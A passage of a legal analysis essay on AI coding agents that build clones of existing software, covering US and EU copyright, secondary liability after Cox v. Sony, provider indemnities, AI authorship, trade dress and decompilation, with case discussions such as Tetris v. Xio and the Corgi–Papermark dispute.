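US copyright infringement does not require intent, so a user who publishes a clone containing Tallybook's reminder letters is liable even if the agent put them there. A court can award up to $30,000 for each work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, provided the owner registered the copyright in time. A shop owner who can't read code can't check whether any of it was copied. Making such users answer for the result is fair only if the agent tells them which sources it used and which parts look risky.

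The owner might also sue the provider as a direct infringer, since the agent runs largely on the provider's machines. US courts usually ask whose deliberate act produced the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on the company's central computers, and a federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. The court distinguished between commanding a machine that obeys automatically and asking an employee, who then operates the copier.

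A coding agent falls between the two. It is a machine that acts on a customer's command, but it chooses what to write and sometimes what to copy. A provider will stress the customer's command. Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", told the judge in CNN's suit against it that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. A vendor suing over a clone would argue that the agent did what an employee does. No US court appears to have ruled on this for a coding agent, and it may be the largest open question about providers' liability.

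### Secondary liability from the Betamax to *Cox*

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. The main US rule comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its owners taped television programmes without permission. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Sony was not liable, because the machine was capable of substantial non-infringing uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Fred Rogers, who presented a children's programme, had testified that he was happy for families to tape it. The law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices had first voted the other way, until Sandra Day O'Connor changed her mind.

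In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court found that a lawful use for a product doesn't protect a company that sets out to promote infringement. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence against Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed file-sharing software. The companies had courted former users of Napster, which had shut down after losing a copyright case. They had not tried to filter out infringing files. Their advertising revenue also rose with use of the software. The Court added that the missing filter alone would not have made them liable.

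*Cox v. Sony* (2026) narrowed the rule much further. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs. Over two years Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement.

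Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of the nine justices. Under his test, a company that provides a service is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. The owner can prove this in just two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as advertising the service for that purpose.
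- **Tailoring:** the provider offered a service with no substantial or commercially significant use apart from infringement.

Under the ruling, a provider is not liable merely because it knows about infringement and does nothing. For more than fifty years, appeals courts had held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa thinks the ruling seems to have ended that approach. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. They thought Cox lacked the necessary intent because it knew which connection somebody had used, but not who had used it.

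*Cox* supports the view that the user should decide, since it leaves responsibility mostly with the person who infringes. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) makes the policy argument that people become reluctant to offer useful services if the law holds them liable for what others do. A coding-agent provider that had to answer for every customer would refuse any request that looked likely to lead to a lawsuit, including many for clones that are lawful under *Altai*.

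### A provider that knows its agent builds clones

A coding agent has many lawful uses, so it can't plausibly be called tailored to infringement. A provider can also know that its customers build clones without knowing that they infringe, because copying function is mostly legal. Even if the provider learned that a particular customer was copying Tallybook's protected code, the *Cox* majority would apparently hold it liable only if it had encouraged the copying. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) and AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* both conclude that AI developers are unlikely to be liable merely because users choose to infringe.

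Copyright owners have mostly accepted this. In August 2026, the judge in the main copyright case against OpenAI permanently dismissed the claims by the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. The newspapers had agreed to drop the claims after *Cox*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The same blog's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) had predicted that most such claims would end this way. Some were weak even before *Cox*. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that a court dismissed one against Anthropic because the music publishers alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics.

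Copyright owners can still sue companies for inducing infringement. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, argued in July 2026 that *Cox* also defeats the film studios' claim against it, because nothing showed that it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material. The studios reply that *Cox* leaves claims about intentional promotion intact, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

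Still, an internet connection is a poor model for a coding agent, because an agent reads the request and writes the program, while Cox carried data without looking at it. Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product, since a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may learn what a particular customer is doing. An agent learns far more than Cox did. In request 5 the user types a confession, which is the kind of specific knowledge that Sotomayor and Jackson found missing. It is unclear whether the law would treat what an agent has read as the provider's knowledge, because the provider's employees may never see the conversation.

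*Cox* also did not change the rules on vicarious liability, which doesn't require knowledge. It applies to a company that can supervise the infringer and benefits financially from the infringement. Most courts accept the power to close an account as proof that the company can supervise. Cox was not vicariously liable because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, so it did not benefit financially from their infringement. A provider that charges by the amount of work earns more from a long cloning job, like the $251 rebuild of gotree. But it would earn as much from any other job of that length, so a copyright owner would probably still have to show that the chance to infringe had attracted customers.

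Trademark and trade secret law may be riskier for providers. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that the Court has now rejected nearly the same standard for copyright, and he expects defendants to challenge the trademark standard too. While that standard remains in force, the similar name in request 3 could expose a provider to more liability than copied code would. Trade secret law applies to anyone who uses a secret they have reason to know was stolen, which is another reason to decline request 5.

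These are US rules, and other countries' rules differ. British law treats authorising someone else's copying as infringement in its own right, but in *CBS v. Amstrad* (1988) the House of Lords held that selling a twin-deck tape recorder did not count as authorisation.

### Whether a rule against clones protects the provider

Before *Cox*, a provider's lawyers might reasonably have worried that a rule against clones would look like an admission that customers were making them. That worry has lost most of its force for contributory copyright infringement, because knowledge alone no longer creates liability. A rule can also help the provider. The Court noted that Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings, suspending service and closing accounts, and Holland & Knight (2026) concludes that such measures helped to show a lack of intent. They evidently don't have to be strict, since Cox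 closed only 32 accounts.

The protection is small, though, because a provider without a rule is in little danger anyway. Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, failing to prevent infringement is not enough to make a company liable. A provider's public statements matter more. Arnold & Porter warn that owners can still point to marketing, product design and internal messages as evidence of intent. A provider that advertised its agent as a way to rebuild products from leaked source code would risk liability even if its usage policy forbade infringement.

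A rule may do some harm outside this area. It could help prove that the provider can supervise its users, although courts would usually infer that anyway. A more serious problem would be a log in which the agent recognises that a name will confuse buyers but still builds the program. In a trademark case, that log might show that the provider had reason to know. So a provider that writes a rule should make sure its agent follows it.

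On balance, a sensible rule probably lowers a US provider's legal risk slightly. Secondary liability doesn't require a provider to refuse to build functional clones, so a provider that refuses needs a different justification, such as fairness to the original's designers.

### Warranties and indemnities

Contracts can shift the cost of a lawsuit from one party to another. In their terms, providers generally require users to promise that they have the right to submit whatever they upload. If the user in request 7 has lied about owning the program, the provider can try to recover its losses from the user, though it will get no more than the user can pay. The promise doesn't bind the real owner, who didn't agree to it and can still sue anyone the law allows.

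Some providers also promise to indemnify their customers, which means defending them against a claim and paying the resulting damages. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced copyright indemnities for business customers between September and December 2023. The table gives the main terms as of 2025. Providers revise them often, and individual contracts may differ.

| Provider | Customers who get the indemnity | Exclusions that matter for a clone |
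|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Commercial customers of its paid Copilot products and its Azure OpenAI service | The customer turned off required filters, tried to infringe, or had no right to use the input |
| Anthropic | Business customers, including those who use its models through its programming interface | The claim arises from the customer's inputs, from changes to the output, from use the customer should have known would infringe, from patents, or from trademark use in trade |
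| OpenAI | Business customers and users of its programming interface | The customer should have known the output was likely to infringe, ignored filters, changed the output, had no right to the input, or used a trademark in trade |
| Google | Customers of certain paid Cloud and Workspace services | The customer meant to infringe or should have known, ignored filters, carried on after a complaint, or used a trademark in trade |

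These exclusions remove most of the protection for anyone who deliberately makes a close copy. Suppose a company uploads screenshots of Tallybook, asks for the same screens and sells the result under a similar name. The exclusions apply because the screenshots are the company's own input, it should have expected a complaint, and it is using the name in trade. Programmers nearly always edit the code before release, so even a company with a more innocent clone may lose protection if the claim concerns the parts they changed.

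An indemnity might still cover problems the customer couldn't reasonably have known about, such as an agent reproducing somebody's code from its training data while building the program in request 2. This division of risk is sensible, because only the provider knows what went into the model and only the customer knows what they plan to do with the program. But it leaves out people on ordinary consumer plans. A large firm with a business contract may have the provider's lawyers to defend it, while the shop owner who wanted to stop paying for Tallybook bears the whole risk.

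### What the user owns

A user who is responsible for a clone may not own much of it. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in an image and named his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court agreed that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 but could still take up the question in a later one.

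Thaler had claimed no creative part in the image for himself, so the court did not decide how much a person has to contribute. The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report and concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make someone the author of the output, even if they are long and detailed. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed. People can still own what they write themselves, any changes they make to the output that are creative enough, and an original selection or arrangement of the parts. Applicants for registration must disclose any AI-written material that is more than trivial.

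On this reasoning, the user in request 2 probably owns any code they wrote and perhaps some of the program's overall arrangement, but not the lines the agent chose. Providers' terms typically give users whatever rights the provider has in the output, but a provider can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. A program can infringe somebody else's copyright even if nobody owns the program, and the user would still have to pay for copied passages that the agent chose.

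Whether copyright protects AI-written code hardly matters to a shop owner who only wants to send invoices, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to sell the clone, because without protection a competitor could copy the AI-written parts line for line. The seller could keep the code secret by running it as a hosted service, or rely on a trademark and good support. Open-source projects have fewer options. A copyleft licence works because people need the copyright owner's permission to distribute the code, and they don't need permission for code that has no owner.

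This also matters for the user in request 7, even if they are telling the truth. Their old copyright still covers any protected expression that survives in the rebuilt program, such as the artwork and the wording. The new code may have no copyright, although the lost code did. They can strengthen their claim to it by writing the important parts themselves, revising the agent's work substantially and keeping a record of both.

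## Whether the clone copies how the product looks

Request 3 differs from request 2 only in that the user wants Tallybook's own screens and a name close to Tallybook's. Neither changes what the program does, but the law protects a program's looks much more than its functions. Someone who thinks it is fine to copy functions can therefore still decline this request, even if the agent would write the code without copying Tallybook's.

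How much the law protects a program's look depends heavily on the kind of program. US courts have strictly protected the look of a puzzle game but have barely protected the look of an office interface.

### *Apple v. Microsoft*

Apple's Lisa and Macintosh computers showed documents and folders as small pictures that people moved around an on-screen desktop with a mouse. When Microsoft released Windows 1.0 with a similar interface, Apple complained. In 1985 the two companies signed an agreement that let Microsoft keep using the visual displays in Windows 1.0 and use them in later products. Apple thought Windows 2.03 looked too much like the Macintosh and sued after its release. It also sued Hewlett-Packard, whose NewWave program ran alongside Windows.

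Judge Pamela Rymer's opinion in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (1994), a case Apple lost, sets out how to compare two interfaces. The owner of the original lists the similarities, and the court removes those that a licence allows and those that copyright does not protect, much as in the *Altai* test. The court then decides how much room a designer had to make different choices. If there was a lot, the original gets "broad" protection and a substantially similar copy infringes, but if there was little, protection is "thin" and only a virtually identical copy infringes.

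Apple got only thin copyright protection, which prohibits only virtually identical copies. The licence covered more than 90% of the disputed features in the two Windows versions and two-thirds of those in NewWave. Much of the rest was an idea or an obvious way of showing one. For example, a picture of a page is a natural icon for a document, and a programmer who wants to show several windows can only tile them or let them overlap. Many computers were also too slow to redraw a window while someone dragged it, so programs moved an outline instead. Apple chose not to argue that the interfaces were similar enough to meet the standard. The dispute had lasted nearly seven years when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in February 1995, according to Cole's *Substantial Similarity in the Ninth Circuit*.

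Interfaces do not necessarily all get thin protection. Rymer relied on both the licence and the limited ways of expressing the ideas, and most makers of clones have no licence. She also wrote that courts have to decide case by case how much protection each work gets. The limited ways of expressing the ideas are still a strong reason for thin protection of business software. An invoicing screen needs a customer, a list of items and a total, and people expect to find them in roughly that order. ArtCraft could make the same argument about Adobe's panels and timelines, but not about any icons it copied.

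However, even thin protection can rule out request 3, because a user who asks for "the same screens" is asking for a virtually identical copy.

### Three cloned games

Much more of a game is left after a court removes the unprotected parts, as Xio Interactive found out. The company wanted to sell an iPhone version of *Tetris*, but the game's owners refused it a licence. Xio researched copyright law, took legal advice, and concluded that it could copy the game's rules and anything that served a function. It downloaded the official iPhone game to work from and released its own, *Mino*, in May 2009, without copying the source code or the exact images.

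In *Tetris Holding, LLC v. Xio Interactive, Inc* (2012), Judge Freda Wolfson ruled against Xio. She agreed that anyone may make a game in which players rotate falling pieces to complete rows. But she held that copyright covered the look and movement of the pieces, the 10-by-20 board, the shadow that shows where a piece will land, and the blocks that fill the screen when the player loses. Xio's expert had admitted that a designer could draw the pieces in an almost unlimited number of ways. Copying some of the smaller features alone might not have infringed, but Wolfson thought an ordinary user could not tell the two games apart. The court later issued a permanent injunction (IPWatchdog, *Tetris Gets Permanent Injunction Against Xio*, 2013).

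Parts of this ruling are debatable. Four squares joined at their sides can make exactly seven shapes (counting mirror images separately), so a designer who chooses four-square pieces has no further choice about the set. A wider board also changes how the game plays. Wolfson answered that Xio could have used other shapes, or a board of 8 by 15 squares. She could say this because *Tetris* depicts nothing in the real world. Earlier courts had found much less to protect in karate and golf games, since every golf game needs clubs and sand traps. An invoicing program is closer to the golf game, because tax law and accounting practice determine much of what it must show.

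The second case concerned *Triple Town*, in which players match objects to turn them into more valuable ones while bears get in the way. Its maker, Spry Fox, had given the publisher 6waves LolApps early access through a closed beta, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Spry Fox's Triple Town triumph sees studio pick up Yeti Town IP*. 6waves then released *Yeti Town*, which replaced the grass with snow and the bears with yetis. Patent Arcade's *New Case* describes the artwork as new but the gameplay as virtually identical, and much of the text as apparently copied. 6waves replied that another company had developed the game independently before 6waves bought it, but seems to have offered no evidence, according to Patent Arcade's *Bears Versus Yetis the Triple Town Copyright Infringement Case*.

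In 2012 the judge refused to dismiss Spry Fox's suit over *Yeti Town*, deciding only that Spry Fox had a plausible case. GamesIndustry.biz's *Triple Town-Yeti Town lawsuit can proceed* quotes him as writing that the games "certainly are" similar, and that the question was whether the similarity amounted to infringement. The companies settled, and Spry Fox took over the rights to *Yeti Town*. Eric Goldman's blog pointed out that players had little reason to play both games. That explains why Spry Fox was angry, but taking a rival's customers is not in itself infringement.

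In the third case, the clone's seller won. *Bang!* is a Wild West card game in which players take secret roles, such as sheriff and outlaw, and play characters with special abilities. *Legends of the Three Kingdoms*, which ZiKo sold in the United States, kept the roles and most of the abilities but moved them to ancient China, with new names and art. DaVinci, the publisher of *Bang!*, sued in federal court in Texas. The court let the claim proceed in 2014 but ruled for ZiKo in 2016, because it regarded the roles and abilities as part of the rules. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit contrasts this case with the one over *Tetris*, since both clones arguably took all of the original's rules but only *Mino* also took its look.

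*Yeti Town* falls between the other two. It had its own artwork but kept the text and the order in which one object turned into the next. New artwork may therefore not be enough if the rest of the expression stays. Still, DaVinci also got past a motion to dismiss and later lost, so Spry Fox might have lost too. Request 6, to recreate a studio's demo with new art, carries a similar risk. The agent could reduce it by designing its own levels, text and sequence of objects.

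### Sony and Tencent

A recent dispute over two much larger games ended without a ruling. Tencent, a Chinese games and internet company, announced *Light of Motiram* in November 2024. Its trailers and pictures showed people in tribal dress hunting animal-shaped machines in a ruined world, which immediately reminded many players of Sony's *Horizon* series. In July 2025 Sony sued in California, calling the game a "slavish clone". Sony alleged that it had earlier rejected Tencent's request to make a *Horizon* game. It also claimed trademark rights in the appearance of Aloy, the red-haired heroine of *Horizon*, and objected to a similar woman in the publicity for *Light of Motiram*.

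Tencent replied that Sony was trying to own the conventions of a genre and was suing over a game nobody could buy yet. By then Tencent had changed some images on the game's store page. In December 2025 the companies announced a confidential settlement, Sony dropped the case for good, and the game disappeared from the Steam and Epic stores. The settlement isn't evidence that Sony would have won, but the case suggests that publicity images alone can start a lawsuit, before anyone has compared how the games play. An agent that makes a clone's store page and trailer therefore has to be as careful with them as with the program.

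### The three elements of trade dress

The maker of a clone can lose a trade dress case even if copyright protects none of the individual features it used, because trade dress cases are about what buyers think, whereas copyright cases are about what the maker took. The owner of an unregistered look has to prove three things.

Trade dress law protects a product's look only if the look isn't functional. In *TrafFix v. Marketing Displays* (2001), a company tried to stop a rival from copying the two springs that kept its road signs upright in the wind. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company because the springs were the reason the signs worked, and its expired patents on them were strong evidence of that. A feature is functional if it is essential to the product's use or purpose, or if it affects the product's cost or quality. If a feature is functional, it doesn't matter that rivals could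 have found another design. Xio relied on *TrafFix*, but Wolfson held that the colour and style of the *Tetris* pieces had nothing to do with why the game worked.

Buyers must also associate the look with one maker, which lawyers call secondary meaning. In *Wal-Mart v. Samara* (2000), Wal-Mart had sent a supplier photographs of Samara's children's clothes and ordered near copies. The Supreme Court held that a product's design is never distinctive from the start, because people usually see an attractive design as a reason to buy the product rather than a sign of who made it. Samara therefore needed evidence that buyers linked the designs to it, such as surveys or years of advertising that drew attention to the designs. Packaging, however, can be distinctive from its first day on sale. A program's screens are probably product design, and the Court told judges to treat doubtful cases as design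 rather than packaging.

Finally, the similarity must be likely to confuse buyers about who made or approved the product. Courts consider how alike the products are, whether they compete for the same customers, how carefully buyers choose, and whether the maker meant to mislead, as some do. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* quotes a former employee of Midnight Works, a Moldovan studio, who said it gave its clones similar names and styles "in the hope of confusing buyers". The employee also said the studio used generative AI for everything from store banners to 3D models. Midnight Works did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

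### What happened to the iPhone's look

Even a famous look can fail the first of these tests. Apple sued Samsung in 2011 over phones that resembled the iPhone, and the next year a jury awarded Apple about $1.05 billion. Part of the award was for diluting the iPhone's trade dress, which means weakening a famous look even if nobody confuses the products. Apple described the look as a rectangle with rounded corners, a flat clear front, and rows of colourful square icons above a fixed row at the bottom.

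In 2015 the Federal Circuit threw out this part of the verdict, worth about $382 million. Samsung had shown that rounded corners help a phone fit in a pocket and survive a fall, and that the icons show users what each program does. Apple argued that it had chosen the design for its beauty and that rivals had alternatives, but the court held that neither point made the features non-functional. An ordinary business program's layout is unlikely to qualify for protection that the iPhone's home screen didn't get.

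Apple did much better with design patents. A US design patent protects the new ornamental appearance of a manufactured article, now for fifteen years from grant. The US Patent Office also grants them for icons and screen layouts if the applicant ties the design to a display. Apple had three in the case, two on the phone's body and one on its grid of icons, and the Federal Circuit upheld the findings that Samsung had infringed all three. After the Supreme Court sent the damages back to be reconsidered, a jury in 2018 awarded Apple $539 million, nearly all of it for the design patents, and the companies soon settled.

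Apple didn't have to prove secondary meaning or confusion about who had made the phones for its design patent claims. A product infringes a design patent if an ordinary buyer who knows the earlier designs would find the two designs substantially the same. As with other patents, independent creation is no defence, so a clean process does not help. An agent can at least search the published drawings, which is easier than finding every patent on a method. The European Union also protects the look of interfaces, for up to 25 years if the maker registers it. Without registration, the maker can still act against copying for three years.

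### Websites

US courts accept that the look of a website can be trade dress, but many owners fail to say exactly what that look consists of. In *Fair Wind Sailing v. Dempster* (2014), a sailing school accused a former instructor of copying its whole way of doing business, including its type of boat, teaching plans and website. The appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the claim because the school had listed a jumble of features without explaining how they formed a single look.

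A seller of maternity clothes got further the same year in *Ingrid & Isabel v. Baby Be Mine*. The seller described its logo's lettering, the pastel colours, the patterned backgrounds, and the clothes and poses of its models. A federal judge in California let the claim go to trial. The features were decorative, and the seller had listed them specifically. Tallybook's maker would have to produce a similar list, and it could not include most of what a customer does on an invoicing screen, because that is functional.

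### Request 3, one feature at a time

The easiest way to find where request 3 goes wrong is to start from request 2, which has a new design, and add back each of Tallybook's features separately. The table assumes that the user plans to sell the program to small firms and Tallybook has no design patents. Tallybook still shows its customer grades as weather drawings and sends late payers rhyming reminders.

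| What the clone takes | Copyright | Trademark and trade dress | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the fields on an invoice | Usually free, since every invoice needs them | Probably functional | Use it |
| The colour scheme | Little or no protection | A problem only if buyers recognise Tallybook by it | Use it if the user insists, but suggest another |
| The weather drawings | Covers them | Could be part of a distinctive look | Draw something else |
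| The rhyming reminders | Covers them | Rarely matters | Write new ones |
| Every screen in full | Covers the drawings, and perhaps the arrangement as a whole | More of a problem the better buyers know the look | Redesign the screens |
| A similar name | Does not cover names | Likely to confuse buyers | Ask for another name |

The agent can accept all of request 3 only if the user gives up both the copied screens and the confusing name. It could start on the functions right away, because the dispute doesn't affect them. The name is probably the more serious problem. An invented name can be distinctive from the day its owner starts using it, so Tallybook's maker wouldn't need the surveys that a claim over the screens would require.

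Some changes to the facts would matter more than further redesign. If the user only wants to train their own office staff, nobody is buying the program, so there is little risk of confusion. Copyright still applies to private copies, but using placeholder drawings would remove most of that risk. If the user works for Tallybook's maker and has its permission, the agent can copy everything, and a message from the company's address would be reasonable evidence of both. If a design patent covered the main screen, the agent might have to change an arrangement that copyright doesn't protect.

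If Tallybook were a puzzle game, its board size and the way its pieces move could also count as expression, so the Claude Code rule against recreating specific games has some legal support.

### Corgi and Papermark

In June 2026 Corgi, an insurance startup backed by the investor Y Combinator, got into trouble for copying another product's look, apparently without having set out to copy anything. It had just launched Dataroom, a tool for sharing confidential documents and seeing who reads them. Coverager's *Corgi launches document tool Dataroom* reports that Corgi first built it for its own insurance staff, who had been using several separate products. Papermark already sold a similar tool, whose source code it publishes.

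Marc Seitz, a co-founder of Papermark, posted side-by-side screenshots of Papermark's product and Corgi's on X. The screenshots showed the same features described in the same words, according to Julie Bort's *Corgi, the Buzzy Y Combinator-Backed Insurance Tech Startup, Says It Didn't Steal*. Seitz accused Corgi of infringing Papermark's copyright and licence, and called Corgi's product "fraud". Corgi's chief executive, Nico Laqua, promised to investigate and soon posted evidence that the two products had different code.

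But Laqua conceded the resemblance. Open Source For You's *Corgi Denies Copying Code In Open Source Dispute* reports that he attributed it to "vibe coding" with AI tools. He also said "we should've leaned more into our own language and visual choices". A spokesperson said the similarities were limited to visual elements on two minor settings pages, and that Corgi had changed them immediately. Papermark does not appear to have sued.

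Corgi's evidence about its code answers only part of the complaint. Copyright doesn't cover a button label like "Allow downloads", but it can cover a few sentences explaining what the button does, whatever code displays them. Wording and code also overlap here, because the text on a settings page is normally stored in the program's source files. If an agent took the sentences from Papermark's public code, it copied from the source even if it wrote all the logic itself.

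A trade dress claim would be weak because few customers see a settings page before they choose a product, and probably few of them associate this one with Papermark. The screenshots don't establish fraud, since matching text doesn't show that anyone at Corgi meant to deceive. On the public evidence, Corgi copied a small amount of text and design, some of which copyright may protect, and fixed it quickly.

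Nobody outside Corgi knows how the wording got there. Laqua spoke of "taking cues from existing products", which could mean an employee gave the agent Papermark's pages as an example. The agent might instead have looked up similar tools by itself, or reproduced Papermark's text from its training data. A saved log of the prompts and the files the agent opened would probably show whether someone supplied the pages.

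### Checking the finished screens

If the agent itself found or remembered the wording, the request may have been innocent, such as "add a settings page for shared links". No check on requests would have caught the problem, so the agent also has to check what it has made.

The agent can check for copying much as the court did in *Apple v. Microsoft*. It opens each finished screen beside the product the user named, or beside two or three leading products if the user named none, and lists what they share. It then crosses off anything that the law, the task or common practice dictates. The remaining similarities reflect somebody's free choices, so the agent replaces them. For longer passages of text, searching for matching sentences is quicker and more reliable than comparing by eye.

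Screenshots are not enough to compare how two games look. According to Madisonian, the judge in the *Triple Town* case wrote that screenshots showed more than a written description but less than playing the games would. An agent that can run both games should compare how the pieces move and what happens when the player loses, since *Mino* copied both. It should also repeat the check after major updates. In a French case described by 404 Media, Rollic Games released its woodcarving game before its rival Voodoo released one, but still lost because of features Rollic added later.

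In a clean process, the monitor makes this comparison and can send back instructions such as "choose different icons for the customer grades" without attaching the original icons.

The check will miss some things. An agent can't compare its work with a product it has never come across, and it can only guess whether buyers associate a colour scheme with one company. The agent may also change too much. Moving the "Save" button to an odd place just to be different would annoy users without protecting anyone. So the agent should replace copied drawings and passages itself, leave ordinary layouts alone, and tell the user about doubtful items, such as a colour scheme close to a competitor's, before the program goes on sale.

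## How the agent learned what to build

An agent could build the same invoicing program from the user's description and a running copy of Tallybook (request 2), from decompiled code (request 4) or from stolen source code (request 5). Customers might see no difference between the finished programs, but a clone built by watching Tallybook run is usually lawful and one built from stolen code almost never is. Whether a clone built from decompiled code is lawful depends on the country, the purpose, and what the user agreed to when they installed the program.

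### Studying a program by running it

In the European Union, customers have a legal right to learn from a program by using it. Article 5(3) of the Software Directive, which dates from 1991, lets anyone entitled to use a copy "observe, study or test" how the program works to find the ideas behind it, without the owner's permission. They must do so while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program in ways they are already entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes this right away.

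World Programming used this right when it built its rival to SAS's statistical software. It studied SAS's Learning Edition, a cheap version whose licence allowed only "non-production" use. The EU's top court held that SAS could not use the licence to stop a licensee from working out the program's ideas, and the English High Court then found that World Programming had stayed within its rights.

An agent that tries inputs and records outputs, as in MirrorCode, is doing the same kind of study. No court seems to have considered whether the customer's right extends to an agent, but an agent that runs on the customer's own computer at their command looks more like a tool than a second user. The right is less clear for hosted software, because it belongs to people who may use "a copy" of the program, and a subscriber to a web service never receives most of the program.

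US law has no equivalent article. Copyright rarely prevents people from observing a program they have lawfully bought, because ordinary use makes no copies that the owner hasn't allowed. The licence terms are more likely to be an obstacle.

### Decompilation

Decompiling involves copying, since the tool reproduces the machine code and translates it. The main US cases concern game consoles, whose makers wanted to control which games ran on them.

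Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console but didn't want Sega's licence, which would have made Sega the only manufacturer of those games. Its engineers decompiled three Sega games and looked for code they had in common, since the console presumably required it. They tested their guesses on a console and wrote a manual describing the requirements without quoting Sega's code. Accolade then wrote its own games from the manual. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the appeals court for the western states held that decompiling is fair use if it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected ideas and functions and the person has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a company could monopolise those functions just by selling its program in a form that people can't read.

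The same court's ruling in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) is more useful to someone who wants to build a clone, because Connectix's product was a substitute for the original. It let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh without buying a PlayStation. Sony argued that Connectix's engineers had copied its BIOS more often than they needed to. The judges replied that the kind of copying had to be necessary, not the number of copies, and that engineers did not have to choose the less efficient of two methods. They accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but considered this the result of legitimate competition.

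*Atari v. Nintendo* (1992) shows how the defence can fail. Nintendo's console would run only cartridges with a chip that carried a program called 10NES. Atari's engineers stripped the chip with chemicals and studied it under a microscope, but couldn't work out the whole program. Atari's lawyers then obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari was already a defendant in a lawsuit over it. The Federal Circuit agreed that reverse engineering can be fair use, but only for someone with an authorised copy. It also noted that Atari's version reproduced parts of 10NES that a cartridge didn't need, which suggested that Atari had copied more than the function.

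European law allows decompilation for a narrower purpose. Under Article 6 of the Software Directive, people may decompile a program without permission in order to make an independently created program interoperate with it or with other programs, on these conditions:

- Decompiling is indispensable for getting the necessary information.
- They have a right to use a copy, or they act for someone who does.
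- The information was not already readily available to them.
- They decompile only the parts that they need.

They may not use what they learn for any other goal, or pass it on unless interoperability requires it. They also may not use it to develop, produce or market a program "substantially similar in its expression". Because that last limit covers only expression, it allows competing programs. A company could decompile the part of Tallybook that saves files so that a rival program can open those files, if the rival has its own code and text. But it could not decompile the sales-tax calculations to offer the same feature, because that has nothing to do with exchanging data.

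The EU's top court recognised one other purpose in *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), holding that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, subject to any conditions in the contract about how to do so.

How much an agent gains from decompiling depends on the program. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, it answered that it reads decompiled code reasonably well but is much less reliable with large programs that the manufacturer has heavily optimised or deliberately obscured. It can make confident-sounding mistakes with those, so somebody has to test the result against the original. The agent therefore often needs to observe the running program even when it has the code.

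### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Accolade and Connectix both argued that they had copied only during development and that their finished products contained little or nothing of the original. In September 2026 a US appeals court rejected a similar argument from Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built an AI search engine for lawyers.

Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. LegalEase's lawyers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. In the 2025 trial ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence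 Inc*, Judge Stephanos Bibas noted that LegalEase had told its lawyers not to paste headnotes straight into the questions. But he found that the lawyers had clearly used 2,243 headnotes to write questions that were too close to them.

Ross's search engine showed customers only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes, so Ross argued that its copying was an intermediate step, like Accolade's. On appeal, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

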